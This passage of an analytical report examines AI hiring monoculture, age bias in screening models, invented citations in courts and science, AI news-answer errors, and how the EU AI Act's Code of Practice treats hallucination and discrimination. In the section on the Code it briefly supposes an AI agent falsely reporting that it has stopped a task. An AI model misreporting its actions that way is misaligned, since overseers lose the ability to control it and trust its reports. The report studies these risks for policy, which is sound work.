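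The finished models agreed more mainly because they relied more on qualifications such as skills and degree subject, so most of that increase was not bias. All ten models were also given the same two people, so a clearly weaker candidate should have lost almost every time. Age was the main exception. Post-training made eight of the ten models less likely to choose older applicants, and the finished models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones with otherwise identical profiles. That gap of almost six points is a better estimate of the exclusion that bias caused than the headline figure of 17.3%.

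Even that gap may not match real hiring. Bone and colleagues used short synthetic profiles instead of full CVs, and fairly small models that could run on a single chip. No recruiter reviewed the choices. The pymetrics data come from real applicants and employers, but the models scored games rather than CVs.

### Whether more people lose out

The five-employer example assumes that each employer accepts everyone its model approves. With independent errors, 99,999 people receive at least one acceptance, compared with 90,000 under the shared model, so the example implicitly adds almost 10,000 openings. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object to this kind of reasoning in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If there are 50,000 jobs for 100,000 applicants, 50,000 people will go without one whichever models the employers use. A shared ranking does not stop the second employer from hiring the first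 employer's runner-up. This convincingly rebuts the claim that monoculture must raise unemployment, but it does not settle who goes without a job.

Hedden and Raghavan show that whether a shared algorithm is more likely than a mixture to shut out an entire group depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If each would rank some group at the bottom, a single shared algorithm is certain to shut out a group when jobs are scarce, while a mixture might not. If none is that biased, a shared algorithm cannot shut out an entire group, but a mixture could by chance. They consider neither assumption obviously more realistic.

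The audit by Bone and colleagues shows a milder case, in which models are biased in the same direction but by different amounts. The penalty for older applicants ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points across the finished models. An older applicant who applies widely faces roughly the average penalty if employers use all ten models, but if they all use one, every older applicant faces that model's penalty everywhere. If nobody knows in advance which model employers will choose, the expected penalty is the same either way, but the worst case is far worse with a single model. The danger resembles that of many banks holding the same investment, and it gives regulators a reason to care about concentration even when the typical model is only slightly biased.

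Some people may also lose out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good algorithm would move people up its ranking as they gained skills and experience. That is a fair answer for skills, but it doesn't help people who are ranked low because of their age. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that a long period out of work makes later interviews less likely, which supports the view of Hacker and colleagues that such harm can be irreversible.

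A shared model has benefits for other applicants. In a simulated market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, Kim and colleagues found that successful applicants got jobs they liked better when every employer used the same model, because the people at the top of the ranking had several offers to choose from. The advantage of applying widely also shrank. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when employers ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. The smaller advantage helps people who have little time to apply.

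### Better rankings, worse hires

Monoculture may also harm employers, even without bias. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that two firms can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate shared algorithm and still make worse hires overall.

For example, two firms each hire one person from four candidates, whose work is worth 10, 6, 5 and 1. A good ranking lists them in that order, and a bad one lists them as 5, 1, 10, 6. Each firm's own recruiters produce the good ranking 60% of the time, independently of the other firm's. The shared algorithm produces it 78% of the time. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available on its list.

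| Firms' choices | Average value of a firm's hire |
|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 6.96 each |
| Only one uses the algorithm | 7.79 with it, 6.89 without it |
| Both use the algorithm | 6.90 each |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, both do slightly worse than they did with recruiters. If the shared ranking is bad, the firms hire the two weakest candidates, whereas a firm using a second, independent ranking would often hire the strong candidate whom the first ranking placed too low.

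The loss in this example is less than 1%, and it disappears once the algorithm is right about 80% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a serious risk to overall welfare in that market. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, employers did best with the latest models from different companies, which were more accurate than a random selection but also more alike. Accuracy may therefore matter more to employers than variety. The main argument for treating monoculture as a systemic risk is what happens to the applicants who lose out.

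### What an audit can find

A shared model should be easier to correct than thousands of recruiters. Hedden and Raghavan point out that its rankings determine outcomes directly, so a discriminatory pattern is easier to trace and remove. One update could then help applicants at every employer, but only if someone first looks for the pattern at the right level.

The history of pymetrics shows how this can go wrong. The company tried to remove bias from each model, and its researchers published an analysis that found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Under those guidelines, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the threshold.

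When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data failed the test for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Pooling the positions had hidden the disparities because different positions favoured different groups. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but its official example also appears to pool a vendor's data from several employers.

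Checking each position separately would reveal this kind of group bias, whichever fairness measure the auditor chose, but not that the same person had failed everywhere, because that requires linking her results across employers. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, collects annual workforce figures from companies, but they are aggregated and anonymous. The people every model rejects may also share no protected characteristic. In their 2022 experiments, Bommasani and colleagues found more homogenization among individuals than among racial groups, so an auditor who compared only group averages would miss much of it. Discrimination lawsuits over hiring tools have the same limitation.

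Bone and colleagues recommend that regulators use standardised audits to measure how much different firms' biases overlap. A regulator could, for example, send the same test applications through many employers' tools and count how many applicants every tool rejects. Vendors could do part of this now, since their records often show how one person fared at several employers, but they have little incentive to publish the results. Pymetrics gave researchers access voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues fear that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They therefore want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

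## When false statements accumulate in courts, science and news

Most false statements from AI systems do not have identifiable victims, whereas an auditor could in principle find the applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool. The case for calling hallucination a systemic risk therefore depends on what happens when false statements accumulate. The argument is that AI systems produce many false statements, people rely on these statements, the statements enter records that others use, and institutions correct them more slowly than AI systems produce them. Evidence from courts, science and news supports some of these premises better than others.

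### Careless speech

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) gave the name "careless speech" to answers that sound confident and helpful but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. They fear that many subtle errors will together degrade a society's knowledge and make it more uniform, causing long-term damage to science, education and democratic debate.

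Holmen had an obvious reason to complain about ChatGPT's reply, but a student who gets the wrong year for a treaty from a chatbot may never find out, and neither may anyone who reads the essay. Responsibility for the mistake is also unclear, because the provider tells users to check the output and the user trusted the tool. In a University of Oxford press release (2024), Wachter said that current incentives favour limiting developers' liability and maximising profit over making models more truthful.

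Whether such errors build up depends on how fast they are corrected as well as how fast they are produced. Suppose AI tools add 1,000 invented references to the scientific literature every year, and editors remove half of the total each year. The total levels off at 2,000, because editors then remove as many as arrive. If they remove only 2% a year, it levels off at 50,000. Even a large total may be a small share of all references, since genuine ones accumulate too. That share rises only while new papers contain a higher proportion of invented references than old ones do. The proportion of invented references over time is therefore better evidence of accumulation than the running total.

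### Invented cases in court

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, usually citations to cases that don't exist. It also includes a few decisions where somebody alleged AI use but the court did not confirm it. The database contained 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026 (Vaquill, a legal data company, 2026) and 2,334 by late November (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

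The United States accounted for 1,492 of the October entries. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 of these, and lawyers for 587. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

These totals can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many court filings contain AI-generated text or how many invented citations went unnoticed. American courts alone receive millions of new cases a year. Charlotin started the database to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts, and he told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". Ochsner reported in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that Charlotin also considers AI good for the legal profession overall.

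The number of new cases may be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the decline largely to better AI models. The latest figures will probably rise as he finds older decisions. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, but he had logged only 117 cases for the fourth quarter, so some of the new entries were for earlier decisions.

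A decline in invented cases may also hide other errors. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that a free search tool can show that a case does not exist, but someone has to read a real case carefully to find that it doesn't support the lawyer's point. Hicks also cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. If models have stopped inventing cases but still misdescribe real ones, the improvement in the database would partly reflect which errors courts can easily detect.

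Counts of British court cases affected by AI depend heavily on the definition used. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 entries in October, but these include suspected and disputed errors as well as confirmed ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a victim's mother into a "tear-jerking" statement for the judge. That was a serious abuse of AI, but not a case of a model inventing a precedent.

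Every entry in Charlotin's database is an error that somebody caught, so the database could equally be evidence that courts catch false citations. Lawyers have a strong incentive to look up the cases their opponents cite, and judges can punish people who invent cases. Florida now requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. These checks are probably weaker when neither side has a lawyer.

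They can also fail. In 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce case because it relied on two cases that did not exist. The wife had to appeal to get this corrected. If an appeal court adopted an invented precedent, lower courts might follow it, and a single hallucination could spread much as a bank's losses do. But the database mainly records what parties filed, so while it is good evidence that invented cases reach judges, it is weak evidence that they become part of the law.

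### Invented references in science

Scientific papers are easier to audit than court filings, because researchers can download millions of them and check whether each cited work exists. In *Fabricated citations*, a research letter in *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) did this for about 2.5 million biomedical papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive. The papers dated from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 and contained 125.6 million references. Of these references, 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier, a number that should lead to one particular article.

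A program looked up each number and compared the article's details with those in the reference. A language model then screened the mismatches for innocent explanations, such as a shortened title. The researchers searched four databases for the remaining references and called a reference fabricated only if it appeared in none of them. In a blind check by three reviewers, 91% of the references the system had called fabricated really were. The check did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed.

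Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the opening weeks of 2026. The rate per reference was about 1 in 24,000 for the whole period, and had risen to about 1 in 7,000 by early 2026 if papers then had the average number of references. The rate per paper helps editors estimate how many manuscripts need attention, while the rate per reference is more useful to readers deciding whether to trust a particular citation.

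*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports a smaller audit by *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI. They took a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, ranked them with software and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of these, at least one reference pointed to a publication that did not seem to exist. If 65 in every 4,000 or so is typical, more than 110,000 of the year's roughly 7 million scholarly publications contain an invalid reference.

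The largest audit allows directly for ordinary human error. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references to known works. Some references had always failed to match, because of odd formatting or because databases had missed the work. They measured this failure rate before chatbots became common, subtracted it from later rates and treated the excess as hallucination. They estimated about 147,000 hallucinated references for 2025 in four collections of papers, assuming that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year.

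| Audit | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers; only references with a PubMed identifier | 1 in 458 papers in 2025; 1 in 277 in early 2026 |
| Naddaf and Quill | All fields, five large publishers, 2025 | About 1 in 60 publications |
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, August 2025 | 0.27% of references |
| Zhao and colleagues | SSRN, an archive of social science papers, August 2025 | 1.91% of references |

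The two audits of PubMed Central disagree, with Zhao and colleagues' rate per reference about twenty times what the *Lancet* figures imply even for late 2025. This is probably partly because Topaz and colleagues skipped references without an identifier, and an invented article has no identifier of its own. Zhao and colleagues' estimate depends on no other cause of failed matches having increased after 2022. That is plausible, because papers whose wording suggested heavier AI use also had more unmatched references. Both audits found a sharp rise from mid-2024, which is stronger evidence than either total.

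Some of the fabricated references may not be hallucinations. Practical Neurology notes that Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause, and that they mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as possible causes. A fraudster who makes up a reference is lying, but one who has a chatbot write the paper may not know which references are false.

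Human authors made many citation errors before AI. Systematic reviews mentioned in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) found errors in about one in four references in medical articles, far more than the share that AI has invented. Most of these errors are less serious than an invented reference, since a reader can usually find the right article despite a misspelt name or wrong year. But human authors also cite real studies for claims the studies don't support, and none of the three audits measured whether AI has made that more or less common. Human error therefore doesn't account for the rise in invented references, but it is still unclear whether scientific citations as a whole have become less reliable.

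Journals rarely correct the invented references they publish. At the time of Topaz and colleagues' audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Many of those papers were only months old, so the figure exaggerates how long errors last. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) that contained unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

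Publishers reply that they stop many more invented references before publication. Naddaf and Quill report that Grounded AI's software flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in published work, and one journal editor rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Both accounts can be true, because Zhao and colleagues' survival figure covers only papers that a journal eventually published, not those that editors rejected. Journals seem to stop invented references mainly by rejecting whole papers, and seldom by correcting the reference lists of the papers they accept.

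Fabricated references that survive can look more credible over time. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, for publications that nobody wrote. These entries exist because other papers cite the publications. A careful author who looks up such a reference may find the entry and take it as confirmation. Zhao and colleagues' own method accepted a reference as real if several papers consistently cited the same title, so it would have accepted a fabricated reference that enough authors had copied.

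The best supported of the four premises is that false statements enter records other people use. Some of the fabricated references already appear in systematic reviews, which combine results from earlier studies and help doctors choose treatments. The errors are also widely scattered. Zhao and colleagues found that most affected papers had only a small proportion of unmatched references, so removing the few worst papers would not solve the problem.

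### AI assistants and the news

The broadest test of AI answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. It followed a smaller BBC test earlier that year. For the EBU test, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity common news questions in 14 languages. Journalists then reviewed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them (DW, 2025).

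They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, such as a missing or misleading attribution, which affected 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies affected 20%, and these included outdated information as well as invented details, so the 45% figure is not a hallucination rate. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%.

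These results are for the assistants of 2025 and may no longer hold for current products, although the EBU was still citing them in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The EBU noted some improvement since the BBC's first test, in which more than half of the answers had significant problems, but warned against comparing the overall results directly. The published results include no rate for human journalists answering the same questions. Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, so they have an interest in the outcome, although hiding the assistants' names at least prevented reviewers from favouring one over another.

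The EBU's deputy director general, Jean Philip De Tender, called the failings "systemic", meaning that they recurred across countries and languages. To use the word in its financial sense, he would also have to show that the errors spread and stop the news system from working.

In a 2026 Reuters Institute survey, 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, up three points in a year. Among those under 35, the figure was 16% (Advanced Television, *Trust in news hits record low*, 2026). Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, 2026), so most would not notice when an answer differs from its source. The Reuters survey also found trust in news at 37%, its lowest since 2015. Many respondents disliked how publishers covered subjects such as immigration and war, and most did not use chatbots for news,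 so this evidence does not justify blaming chatbots for the low trust.

A wrong answer in a private chat disappears unless somebody repeats it, but it becomes part of a record when a publisher prints it. In June 2026 Techdirt reported that a website called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in the previous two months. A reporter or chatbot that relied on the site could quote them again, but one careless website is little evidence of how often this happens.

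### False statements in training data

AI developers train new models partly on text from the internet, which now includes the output of older models. Zhao and colleagues warn that future models may learn today's hallucinations from published papers. They don't test this, and the warning combines two dangers that need different remedies.

One danger is model collapse, a general loss of quality when models are trained on other models' output. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on human text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. The models got steadily worse and lost rare patterns first. The damage was minor when the researchers kept 10% of the original human text in each round.

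Developers are unlikely to throw away all their older data. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed why this matters using linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data. If each generation's output replaces the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the output is added to the existing data, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the total and adds only 1/n² as much error as the first. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, the error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first model, however many generations follow. They found the same contrast in experiments with small language models.

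Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found, also in 2024, that selecting the better outputs before training on them could prevent collapse, even with an imperfect filter. Together, these experiments are good evidence that AI text doesn't necessarily ruin later models, though they used far smaller models than commercial ones.

The other danger is that a model learns one particular falsehood, which fresh human data may not prevent. Kalai and colleagues' theory implies that models are most likely to make mistakes about facts that are rare in their training data. If forty human authors copy the same invented reference, it is no longer rare, and a model may repeat it as reliably as a real one. A developer could remove it by checking every reference against a database, provided the database doesn't list it as genuine. A chatbot that searches the web could repeat it without any new training. How often either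 kind of repetition happens is unknown.

### From copying to reliance

The least supported premise is that people rely on false statements in ways that change what they do. Lawyers and scientists who submit invented citations have clearly relied on a chatbot to write them. It is much harder to show that a judge, doctor or voter then made a different decision because of a false citation. The order that the Georgia court overturned is a rare example of a decision based partly on false citations.

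Many invented references probably have little effect. In one case that Naddaf and Quill describe, a dental journal corrected a paper after a computer scientist noticed a garbled citation of his work, and a co-author said the error had not affected the conclusions. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics, criticised the *Lancet* audit for not separating references that a paper's findings depend on from less important ones, according to infoDOCKET's *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (2026). He considers inaccurate or biased citations of real work a bigger problem and much harder to detect.

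In one 2025 article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that Topaz and colleagues checked were fake, so a surgeon who trusted it would have misjudged how much evidence existed. Review articles, which doctors often read instead of the original studies, had a fabrication rate 57% higher than that of other papers.

Researchers could measure the effect by removing invented studies from the systematic reviews that cite them and checking whether any conclusion changes. An invented study cited in the introduction would probably make no difference, but one that supplied a figure for the combined result could change the recommended treatment. For courts, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of judgments, including those nobody appealed.

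## Hallucination and bias under the EU's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act's strictest duties for model providers concern systemic risk, but the Act is unclear about whether that includes hallucination and bias. One of its recitals gives false and discriminatory content as examples, yet its definition covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. So even proof that invented references had harmed patients, or that shared software had shut older people out of work, would not automatically bring either failure under these duties. Experts drafting the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary guide to the duties, at first planned to make every signatory assess large-scale discrimination, then dropped the idea. They never planned a similar rule for hallucination.

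### Recital 110 and the definition

Article 55 of the Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks and their sources, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can add other models based on their impact, which it judges partly by how many people use them.

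The European Commission's *Recital 110* gives examples of what the legislators considered systemic risks, including negative effects from "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content". It also lists "harmful bias and discrimination" among the dangers that international approaches have identified. It does not use the word hallucination, but a hallucinated statement is false content. It is less certain whether one chatbot reply to one user, such as Holmen's, counts as dissemination.

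The recital also lists model reliability and model fairness among the factors that influence systemic risks. An unreliable or unfair model can therefore make other risks worse, and the false or discriminatory content it produces can itself be a risk. The Code of Practice later used both ideas, which has caused some confusion about hallucination.

A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, but hallucination and bias also occurred in earlier systems. Chatbots invented court cases in 2023, and Amazon's recruiting tool marked down women's CVs years before that. If "specific" means that only the most advanced models pose the risk, some of the recital's examples cannot qualify.

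### Discrimination in the drafts

The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting of the Code, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. The table shows how each version treated hallucination and bias.

| Version | Discrimination | Hallucination and false content |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Compulsory risk; "Bias" a source of risk | Misinformation part of a compulsory risk; "Confabulation" a source |
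| December 2024 | Compulsory risk; "Discriminatory bias" a source | Tendency to "hallucinate" a source |
| March 2025 | Optional risk | False content an optional risk |
| July 2025 (final) | Example to consider; "discriminatory bias" a source | False content an example to consider; tendency to "hallucinate" a source |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks, including "Large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". Another, persuasion and manipulation, extended to large-scale misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". That is close to what Wachter and colleagues fear from careless speech. Misinformation usually means false information spread without intent to deceive, so this entry could have covered hallucinated answers on a large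 scale.

About a month later, in December 2024, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dropped misinformation from the entry and limited it to harmful manipulation, such as election interference, that depends on advanced capabilities. The earlier version of the entry was the closest hallucination came to being on the compulsory list.

The December draft kept discrimination on the list and described it in more detail. Its examples were the widespread use of models in "high-stakes automated decision systems" and models that pass illegal discriminatory patterns to many downstream products. Both fit the hiring case well. The entry excluded intentional misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the word "illegal" was also too narrow (CDT, 2024). It argued that companies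 might test for too little because it was unclear how discrimination law applied to these models, and that EU law does not protect some disadvantaged groups, such as poor people.

The second draft was also inconsistent about discrimination. It described discrimination as a risk from "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies. But the first consideration it listed for choosing systemic risks was whether a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, and a tendency to rank women low is not a capability. The next draft resolved this conflict in a way that weakened the case for treating discrimination as a systemic risk.

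In March 2025 the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) committed providers to "selecting" the systemic risks significant enough to need further assessment. According to *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025), only four risks remained compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The optional list included "risk to non-discrimination" and risks from false content.

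CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) describes the practical consequences of the move. Providers had to define levels of risk, including an unacceptable one, for each compulsory risk but not for optional risks. Independent assessors had to examine only the risks that the provider had identified, so a company that left out discrimination would not face an outside check on it. Providers were to select an optional risk only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities.

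### The argument over the change

According to CDT, the third draft described these risks as "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as the GDPR and the Digital Services Act. This makes sense for the hiring case, because the developer of a general-purpose model does not know which decisions its customers will use it for.

CDT replied that the other rules leave gaps. A product built on one of the most advanced models may fall outside the Act's high-risk category. Even in a high-risk product, the vendor has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by supplying technical information. CDT argued that the vendor would therefore not have to manage a bias in someone else's model, since redesigning the product would not change the model. Under the draft, vendors would also receive little information about the data behind the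 model.

This reply is partly right. A vendor of CV software can't retrain a model it doesn't own, but it can make other design choices, such as removing names before the model sees a CV or switching to another model. Switching helps less if rival models share the bias, as Bone and colleagues found for older applicants. In that case, the model's developer is better placed than any vendor to fix the problem.

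The drafters had recognised in the second draft that a provider might be able to assess a risk without being able to mitigate it. As a compromise, they could have required model providers to test for discrimination and report the results to vendors, who would then address it in their products. This would have answered the argument about products without assuming that a developer can foresee every use.

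Another reason given for the change was that compliance would be easier if the Code followed safety frameworks many companies already had, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from campaign groups and researchers. The signatories said these frameworks were inadequate and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a workshop on the Code defended lighter duties so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation.

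Company practice is a poor basis for deciding which risks belong in a law. If companies omit discrimination from their frameworks, and the Code omits it because they do, no company has a reason to add it. The second draft had used a more useful criterion, whether companies, scientists or others had shown that aspects of a risk could be assessed. Discrimination easily meets it, because researchers have been running bias audits on language models for years.

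The Act also requires the Code's drafters to take account of international approaches, and each side could find some support in them. The four compulsory risks resemble those in company safety frameworks. But Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point out that the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI includes harmful bias and discrimination, and that most of Recital 110 comes from that code. The joint letter cites the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which lists biased output among the established harms of general-purpose AI. That report classifies bias as a malfunction, however, so it is clearer support for testing for bias than for calling bias systemic.

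The most important disagreement was over the word "specific". The drafters took it to exclude risks that do not result from high-impact capabilities. In March 2025 the members of the European Parliament who had led the negotiations on the Act and a representative of the Spanish presidency protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president. They argued, according to a summary by Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, that risks to human rights can also result from the large-scale adoption of a model. One of those colleagues, Caroli, had helped to draft the Act as a parliamentary staffer.

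The negotiators' best argument comes from the way the Act selects models. The Commission can put a model in the top group because of its impact, even if training it took less computing power than the threshold. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, an early 2025 model that fell below the threshold by its developer's account. If the Commission had designated R1 because it had many users, it would have been strange to tell DeepSeek to ignore the risks those users created.

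The wording of the definition supports the drafters' reading. A risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and must also have a significant impact on the EU market, and reach is only one way to meet the second condition. Judges usually give more weight to the text legislators adopted than to what some of them later say they meant. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter took the same view in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calling specificity the "core component" of the definition. They had drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers, and they asked the Commission to confirm that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

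Their statement also shows a problem with this approach. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years. Most would not be among the most advanced, so if only frontier risks count, their providers would have extra duties but few risks to apply them to. The chairs wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or let providers contest it. Either change would remove the mismatch by reducing the number of models covered, but it would not reduce bias in any model.

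### What the final Code requires

The final version of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, from July 2025, restored some of what the third draft had removed. Under Measure 2.1, a provider draws up its list of systemic risks in two ways. One is to include the four risks specified in Appendix 1.4, which are compulsory, as they were in the third draft. These four do not include hallucination or discrimination, although the entry on manipulation mentions "exploitation based on protected characteristics".

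The provider must also search for further risks, in three steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that its model could pose and that might be systemic.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each one.
3. It decides which of them are systemic.

For the first step, Appendix 1.1 lists five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and gives examples that signatories "will draw upon". The examples include non-discrimination and the risk from "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content". A provider therefore has to consider discrimination and false content, but it may conclude that neither is a systemic risk of its model.

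That conclusion is fairly easy to reach from Appendix 1.2, which repeats the conditions in the Act's definition as "essential characteristics". The first is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Six other characteristics, such as growing with the model's reach or being hard to reverse, are only contributing factors. A risk could have all six and still not count as systemic because it lacked an essential one.

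Suppose a provider tests its new model on pairs of CVs and finds that it approves women two percentage points less often than equally qualified men. The harm would affect a fundamental right, and it could spread widely because many software firms will build the model into hiring products. But if the provider's previous model had the same gap, the provider could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and leave it off its list of systemic risks.

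Leaving a risk off the list of systemic risks removes most of the later duties. For every systemic risk a provider identifies, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk, keep monitoring after release and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the provider must reduce the risk and assess it again. These duties do not apply to a two-point gap that the provider has already judged not to be systemic.

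Even a provider that did identify discrimination might not need an independent external evaluation of that risk. The Code lets a provider compare a new model with a "safe reference model", which can be one that went on sale before the Code's publication. If the new model scores no worse on suitable tests and doesn't differ in any other way that would increase the risk, it counts as similarly safe and is exempt from the evaluation. An older model can't be the reference if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but without such grounds, the bias of a model from 2024 could become the standard for its successors.

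### Hallucination as a source of risk

Appendix 1.3.2 of the Code lists model propensities, including a tendency to "hallucinate", to produce misinformation, or to obscure sources of information. The next entry is discriminatory bias. The Code treats everything in this appendix as a potential source of systemic risk. Its glossary defines such a source as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or with other factors.

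This appendix lists hallucination among the things that might cause a systemic risk, so the Code does not make it a systemic risk in itself. Hacker and colleagues come close to saying that it does when they write that the Code "explicitly recognizes hallucinations as a potential systemic risk" and cite the appendix as evidence. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* more accurately describes hallucination as a propensity that companies must take into account when they look for risks.

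The difference affects what a provider has to measure. If hallucination were a specified systemic risk, every signatory would have to test for it and decide how much was acceptable. Because it is instead a source of risk, a provider has to consider it only when it contributes to a systemic risk that the provider has identified. For example, an AI agent that falsely reports having stopped a task is harder for people to control, so its provider should consider such reports when assessing loss of control. A false accusation like the one against Holmen contributes to none of the four specified risks. Unless a provider decides that false content is a systemic risk of its model, it could follow the Code without measuring how often the model accuses innocent people of crimes.

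The Code addresses discrimination a little more directly. Appendix 1.1 names non-discrimination as something that may be at risk, and another part of Appendix 1.3 lists capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". Hacker and colleagues therefore have a stronger basis for citing the Code in support of treating large-scale discrimination as systemic, though the provider still makes the initial decision.

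According to the Code's own text, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and companies that don't sign it must satisfy Article 55 in some other way. The AI Office could therefore decide that a provider was wrong to leave discrimination off its list. The Office had already noted in the second draft that systemic risk must mean the same thing for all providers, and that some of the lists might belong in its own guidelines instead.

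### Three readings of "specific"

Much depends on which of the three readings of "specific" described earlier is right. Applied to the two failures, they give quite different results.

| A risk is specific if ... | Discrimination | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| only the most advanced models pose it | Excluded | Excluded |
| it is significantly higher in the most advanced models | Qualifies, according to Hacker and colleagues | Doubtful |
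| the most advanced models have the ability that causes it, even if others do too | Could qualify | Could qualify |

Hacker and colleagues adopt the reading in the middle row. They point out that the Act defines risk by probability and severity, which both come in degrees, and that Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with model capabilities. The most permissive reading would treat ordinary text generation as a high-impact capability. The Code is also evidence against that reading, because its list of capabilities includes more specialised skills such as cyber offence.

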